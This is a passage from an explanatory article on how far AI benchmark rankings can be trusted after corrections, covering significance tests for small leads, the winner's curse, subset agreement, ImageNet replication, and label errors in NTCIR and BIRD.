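In this model, a weaker system gains more from the same cue because it has more unsolved items that the cue can help with. If all systems used the cue equally well, removing it would lower the weakest systems' scores the most. But on VSI-Bench the two leading systems lost the most, which suggests that they used the cue better than the other systems did (a higher $u$).

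The model assumes the corrected items are as hard as the old ones, which is uncertain whenever people write new items. It also assumes a cue never lowers a system's score, but one of the speech detectors improved when researchers trimmed the non-speech from the recordings, so its $u$ would have to be negative.

### Gaps that are too small to rank

Some changes in ranking don't need to be explained by cues, because the original order was already largely luck. On a benchmark with 500 tasks, a lead of 0.8 percentage points amounts to four tasks, and a different set of 500 similar tasks could easily have erased it.

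To see how easily, compare two systems task by task. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only the first system solves and $c$ the number that only the second solves. For each task, let $d_i$ be 1 if only the first solves it, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if they both succeed or both fail. The average of $d_i$ over $n$ tasks is the gap between the two scores, $D = (b-c)/n$. Since $d_i^2$ is 1 on exactly $b+c$ tasks, the variance of $d_i$ is $(b+c)/n - D^2$. Dividing by $n$ and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gap:

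$$\text{SE}(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose the first system alone solves 32 tasks and the second alone solves 28. The gap is 0.8 points, about half the standard error of 1.55 points. With this much disagreement, the leader would need to be ahead by about 15 tasks, or three points, to pass the usual 5% significance test. Treating the scores as results on two separate sets of tasks would give an even larger standard error, about 2.6 points for systems that solve 79% of the tasks.

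Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, compared neighbouring entries in the top 30 of SWE-bench Verified, using the stored results. Two entries tied for first place, each solving 396 of the 500 tasks. They solved 378 of the same tasks, and each solved 18 that the other did not. Liu and colleagues applied McNemar's test to each of the 29 pairs of neighbours. If $b$ tasks were solved only by one entry and $c$ only by the other, the test gives the probability that $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as $b$ to $c$. For a split of 32 to 28, that probability is about 70%. None of the 29 gaps was significant or close to it.

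Even so, 194 of the 435 pairs among the top 30 systems differed significantly, or 41 after a strict adjustment for making so many comparisons. The test can also distinguish neighbouring systems when their scores are further apart. On the original benchmark, with 2,294 tasks and scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, it found significant differences in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

When stricter tests reorder the leading systems on SWE-bench Verified, many of the reversals are probably between systems that nobody could have ranked reliably before.

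Deleting easy tasks can widen the gaps between systems' scores, but it does not help a benchmark tell the systems apart. The top ten systems all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed the same 51. Liu and colleagues re-scored the top 30 on only the 209 tasks on which the top 20 did not all get the same result. The range of scores grew from 8.8 points to 18.7, but the test still could not separate any neighbouring pair, because a paired comparison already ignores tasks on which both systems do equally well.

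The mix of tasks can also determine which system ranks first when scores are close. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) gave each of the benchmark's 12 software projects equal weight instead of counting every task equally, without changing any task, patch or test. One of the two leaders fell from 79.2% to 76.8%, while TRAE fell only from 78.8% to 78.0% and took first place. Huang then compared all 45 pairs of systems in the top ten, counting a lead as established only if it was statistically significant and at least two points. In 39 pairs neither system had such a lead, and no lead was significant after Huang adjusted for testing all 45 pairs at once.

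### Why the top score is usually too high

The system with the highest score was probably lucky as well as good, so its score tends to overstate its ability. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose ten systems would each solve 75% of similar tasks in the long run. On a test of 500 tasks, each score has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and if their luck is independent, the best of the ten will score about 78% on average. The effect is smaller for real systems because they tend to succeed on the same tasks.

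Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, used resampling to estimate how much luck inflates the top score on a benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, they drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and ranked the 173 entries in their snapshot on that sample. They then measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. They repeated this 5,000 times and scaled the average difference down to account for the full benchmark's larger size. The resulting estimate was 0.90 points, which lowers the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%.

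The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated overstatement. Xu and colleagues also used the resamples to group entries whose plausible ranks overlap, and the leading group contained 13 of the 173 entries.

Results were similar on most of the 14 benchmarks examined. The correction to the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and 12 benchmarks had more than one system in the leading group. The largest correction was on an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks, where 19 of 81 models were in the leading group. As a check, the winner was picked using half of each benchmark's tasks and scored again on the other half. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it.

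Because of the winner's curse, a leading system's score can be expected to drop a little on any new set of items, even if nobody has removed a cue. This effect is too small to explain the 16.8 points that cogcomp lost on the new story endings, since the old test had 1,871 items and a standard error of about one point. But if a system leads by half a point and then loses first place on a corrected dataset, luck is enough to explain the change.

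### Why a subset agrees with the full benchmark

When a correction only deletes items, the new ranking has to agree with the old one to some extent, because the remaining items contributed to both. Suppose two systems are equally good and only luck separates them. If the subset contains a share $f$ of the items, the gap on the subset and the gap on the full benchmark have a correlation of $\sqrt{f}$. For gaps that follow a normal distribution, the same system is then ahead on both with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\sqrt{f})/\pi$. The expected tau is twice this probability minus one:

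$$E[\tau] = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{f}.$$

If a ranking were due entirely to luck, the expected tau between the ranking on all the items and the ranking on a random half of them would be 0.50. For the 60% of pairs that remain in the cleaned TruthfulQA, it would be 0.57. Such a ranking would therefore seem to survive a correction fairly well. Between two halves that share no items, the expected tau would be zero, so the median of 0.81 that Graham and colleagues found between the two halves of the WMT tests is more impressive than the same figure would be between a subset and the full set.

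Real systems differ in ability, so random subsets usually agree with the full benchmark much better than this. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reports such figures for the ten leading models on an 899-question benchmark.

| Share of questions kept at random | Average tau with the full ranking | Leader unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.89 | 94% of samples |
| 70% | 0.93 | 98% |
| 90% | 0.97 | 100% |

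If removing half of these questions because of a cue gave a tau of 0.89, the removal would have changed the ranking no more than removing half at random. The tau after a cue-based removal should therefore be compared with the tau after random removal, not with 1. For the cleaned TruthfulQA, the 95% interval for rho runs from 0.81 to 0.99, which includes the average for random subsets. *BenchBrowser* (2026), which selects benchmark items by search, adds a second control that compares two independently drawn random samples with each other. This shows how repeatable a ranking is at that sample size, without comparing a sample with the full set it came from.

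A control based on the whole ranking can still miss changes among close competitors. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for questions on which some families of language models, such as Llama or Qwen, do better or worse than expected from their general ability. Within each subject and level of difficulty, they kept the half of the questions where these differences were smallest. They used some developers' models to select the questions and ranked other developers' models, so that the selection would not be tailored to the models being ranked. The control was 1,000 random subsets of questions with the same mix of subjects and difficulty.

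The table shows how often two models from different families changed places if their original scores were within one point of each other.

| Benchmark | Tau for the whole ranking | Close pairs reversed | Close pairs reversed by random removal (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.92 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.92 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 0.93 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.95 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
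| WinoGrande | 0.90 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, nearly half of the close pairs reversed, close to the rate expected by chance, although the overall ranking barely changed. On WinoGrande, removing the selected questions had no more effect than removing questions at random. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks. The questions that Zheng and Yang dropped do not necessarily contain unintended cues, because one family may simply know more about a topic. But their results show that the order of close competitors can depend on which legitimate-looking questions a benchmark includes.

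### ImageNet: lower scores in nearly the same order

The best-known case of a ranking that survived used new test items rather than a subset of the old ones, so shared items can't explain the result. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. They also made a new test set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures.

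"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" tested whether years of tuning on the same test images had made the scores misleading; it did not remove a known cue. On new test sets, all the models lost accuracy, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but few changed rank.

| ImageNet model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original place | New place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
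| pnasnet_large_tf | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| nasnetalarge | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| resnet152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| vgg19_bn | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| alexnet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Even here the top-ranked model changed, but the old and new leaders had the same accuracy to one decimal place. Recht and colleagues calculate that the drop in accuracy on ImageNet equals about five years of progress in the field. The original scores therefore badly overstated how often these models are right, but they were still a reasonable guide to which model to use.

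Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. Chance was too small, since the error in a score on 10,000 images is about one point. Excessive tuning to the old test images should have affected the later models most, because their designers had more earlier results to learn from. In fact the later, better models lost slightly less. The relation between the two ImageNet scores was close to a straight line:

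$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%.$$

A slope above 1 means that an improvement on the old test went with a slightly larger improvement on the new one. This left the third explanation, that the new images were a little harder. Recht and colleagues reproduced the original accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images.

A cue that every model used equally well would also produce a slope above 1. In the simple model above, the corrected score is $a = (S - pu)/(1 - pu)$, so the slope is $1/(1-pu)$. But that line always maps 100% to 100%, whereas the ImageNet line would map 100% to about 91%. If the ImageNet line holds up to 100%, a shared cue could not explain the whole drop.

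Moritz Hardt and colleagues later tested whether such rankings stay stable under much larger changes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes two of their datasets, LAIONet and ImageNot, on which scores differed greatly from those on ImageNet but rankings stayed stable. ImageNot consists of noisy web data chosen to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. Salaudeen and Hardt trained six learning algorithms on it, each of which had improved results on ImageNet, and found similar gains.

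In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) acknowledges that researchers may over time build models that exploit artifacts in the data. But a web page of the same name from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems calls rankings, as opposed to scores, "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Consistent with this emphasis on rankings, *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) found that the make-up of the data affected rankings less than it affected scores. It compared rankings on samples containing increasing amounts of a given feature with rankings on 200 random samples.

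The rankings on ImageNot were probably stable partly because all six algorithms were trained on the same data, so each had the same opportunity to learn any cues it contained. In the simple model, their values of $u$ were probably similar. Language models differ much more in their training data, and only some have been trained on a test's format or its questions.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tries to correct for this by giving every model the same preparation for a task before testing it. Earlier researchers did this with training examples, which the new method doesn't need. Models ranked quite differently on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, before the preparation, and the two rankings agreed much better afterwards. However, equal preparation doesn't remove a cue, and it may teach every model to use it. In the example with A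 and B, raising A's $u$ to 0.9 restores A's lead, even though both scores are then far too high.

In the argument task, the systems did not have equal opportunities to learn the cue. GIST had first been trained on inference data in which "not" was also a cue, and its large lead disappeared on the mirrored items. The image classifier results are therefore a weak reason to trust a ranking in which one system had special access to a cue.

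### Errors that favour nobody

A benchmark can also be wrong for reasons that have little to do with cues. NTCIR is a Japanese series of competitions in search and related tasks. In its web search competitions, assessors judge which pages are relevant to each topic, and organisers use these judgements to score the ranked lists of pages that teams submit. *Corrected Evaluation Results of the NTCIR … English Subtasks* (Sakai, Tao and colleagues, 2022) reports that a software bug corrupted the judgements in three successive competitions.

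The organisers had given some assessors the pages in order of likely relevance and others the same pages in random order. The program identified a page only by its topic and position in the list and did not record which list the assessor had seen, so many judgements were attached to the wrong page. In the first of the three competitions, this affected 54 of 80 topics. In the second, eight assessors had judged every topic, and half of their judgements were wrong. The organisers noticed the bug only during the third competition, when they examined why their own judgements disagreed so much with those of other assessors.

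Because the error was systematic, the judgements could be attached to the right pages and the submitted lists re-scored. The main results hardly changed. In the first competition, the same list from the team THUIR still scored highest on the main measure, nDCG, which gives more credit for relevant pages near the top. In the second, the same three lists formed the leading group, although a different one of them now had the highest average, by only 0.6869 to 0.6866.

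The bug had mainly made the systems harder to tell apart. On another measure, nERR, the original results of the first competition showed no significant differences among the 20 submitted lists. With the corrected judgements, each of the top three lists was significantly better than five others.

This is what one would expect from errors that are unrelated to any system's method. Suppose a test has two possible answers and a share $q$ of its labels are wrong at random. A system that is really right on a share $a$ of the items will score

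$$a(1-q) + (1-a)q = q + (1-2q)a.$$

If one label in five is wrong, systems with true accuracies of 60% and 50% score 56% and 50%. The order is the same, but the gap shrinks from ten points to six, so chance can reverse the order more easily. An unintended cue can reverse the order even without the effect of chance, because it gives an advantage to the systems that use it.

Marking errors do not always affect all systems equally. Huang describes AgentRewardBench, a benchmark of web-browsing agents with labels from human experts and from a language model, GPT-4o-mini. The experts' labels put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while GPT-4o-mini's labels put GPT-4o first. Of the attempts that the experts judged to be failures, GPT-4o-mini marked 18% as successes.

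### BIRD: a hidden test from the same source

Labeling errors can also become cues if annotators keep making the same mistakes. In the BIRD benchmark, systems translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Suppose BIRD's annotators often forget to remove duplicate rows from an answer. A system trained on their queries may learn to leave duplicates in, and it will then match faulty reference answers that a system that correctly removes them will not.

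Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, estimate that about 37% of the reference answers in BIRD's public development set are wrong, with a 95% interval of 30% to 43%. They had four language models write their own queries for each of the set's 1,534 questions. Their system compares these queries and their results with the reference, and learns which model to trust on which kind of query. It flagged 571 questions, and Zhou and colleagues checked 200 questions by hand to adjust for its false alarms and misses. Of the 68 errors in that sample, 47 remained after BIRD's maintainers reviewed the data in November 2025.

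BIRD's official ranking uses a hidden test set whose labels outsiders can't inspect. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for indirect evidence. They first calculated how far correcting the development set could change the gap between two systems. In the worst case, each corrected answer gains one system a point and costs the other one, so the gap shifts by two questions. With 564 such corrections in random directions, the standard deviation is at most

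$$\frac{2\sqrt{564}}{1534} = 3.1\text{ points}.$$

On this assumption, a lead has to exceed about 5.1 points to be reliable, and the top system on the development set can't be reliably distinguished from the next 20.

If the hidden test were clean, these unreliable gaps should often reverse there. Zhou and colleagues calculated an expected tau of 0.41 between the two rankings of the top 30 systems, which means about 30% of pairs would be in a different order. The actual tau was 0.664, with about 17% of pairs in a different order. They suggest that the hidden test contains similar errors, and that systems that match the annotators' mistakes on one set score higher on the other as a result.

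However, the calculation depends heavily on a worst-case assumption, and Zhou and colleagues accept that they may have overestimated the uncertainty. If only a quarter of the corrections changed the gap between two systems, each by one question, the standard deviation would be under 0.8 points. Many small leads would then be real, and the two rankings would agree well even if the hidden test had no errors. The high tau is therefore only weak evidence of shared errors.

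A better reason for suspicion is how organisers build such benchmarks. If the same process produced both sets, it probably introduced similar errors into both. Zhou and colleagues also cite an audit by Jin and others in which correcting errors in two SQL benchmarks moved some systems by up to nine places, so at least some such errors affect systems unequally. BIRD's organisers could settle the question by correcting a random sample of the hidden answers and re-scoring the submitted systems on it.
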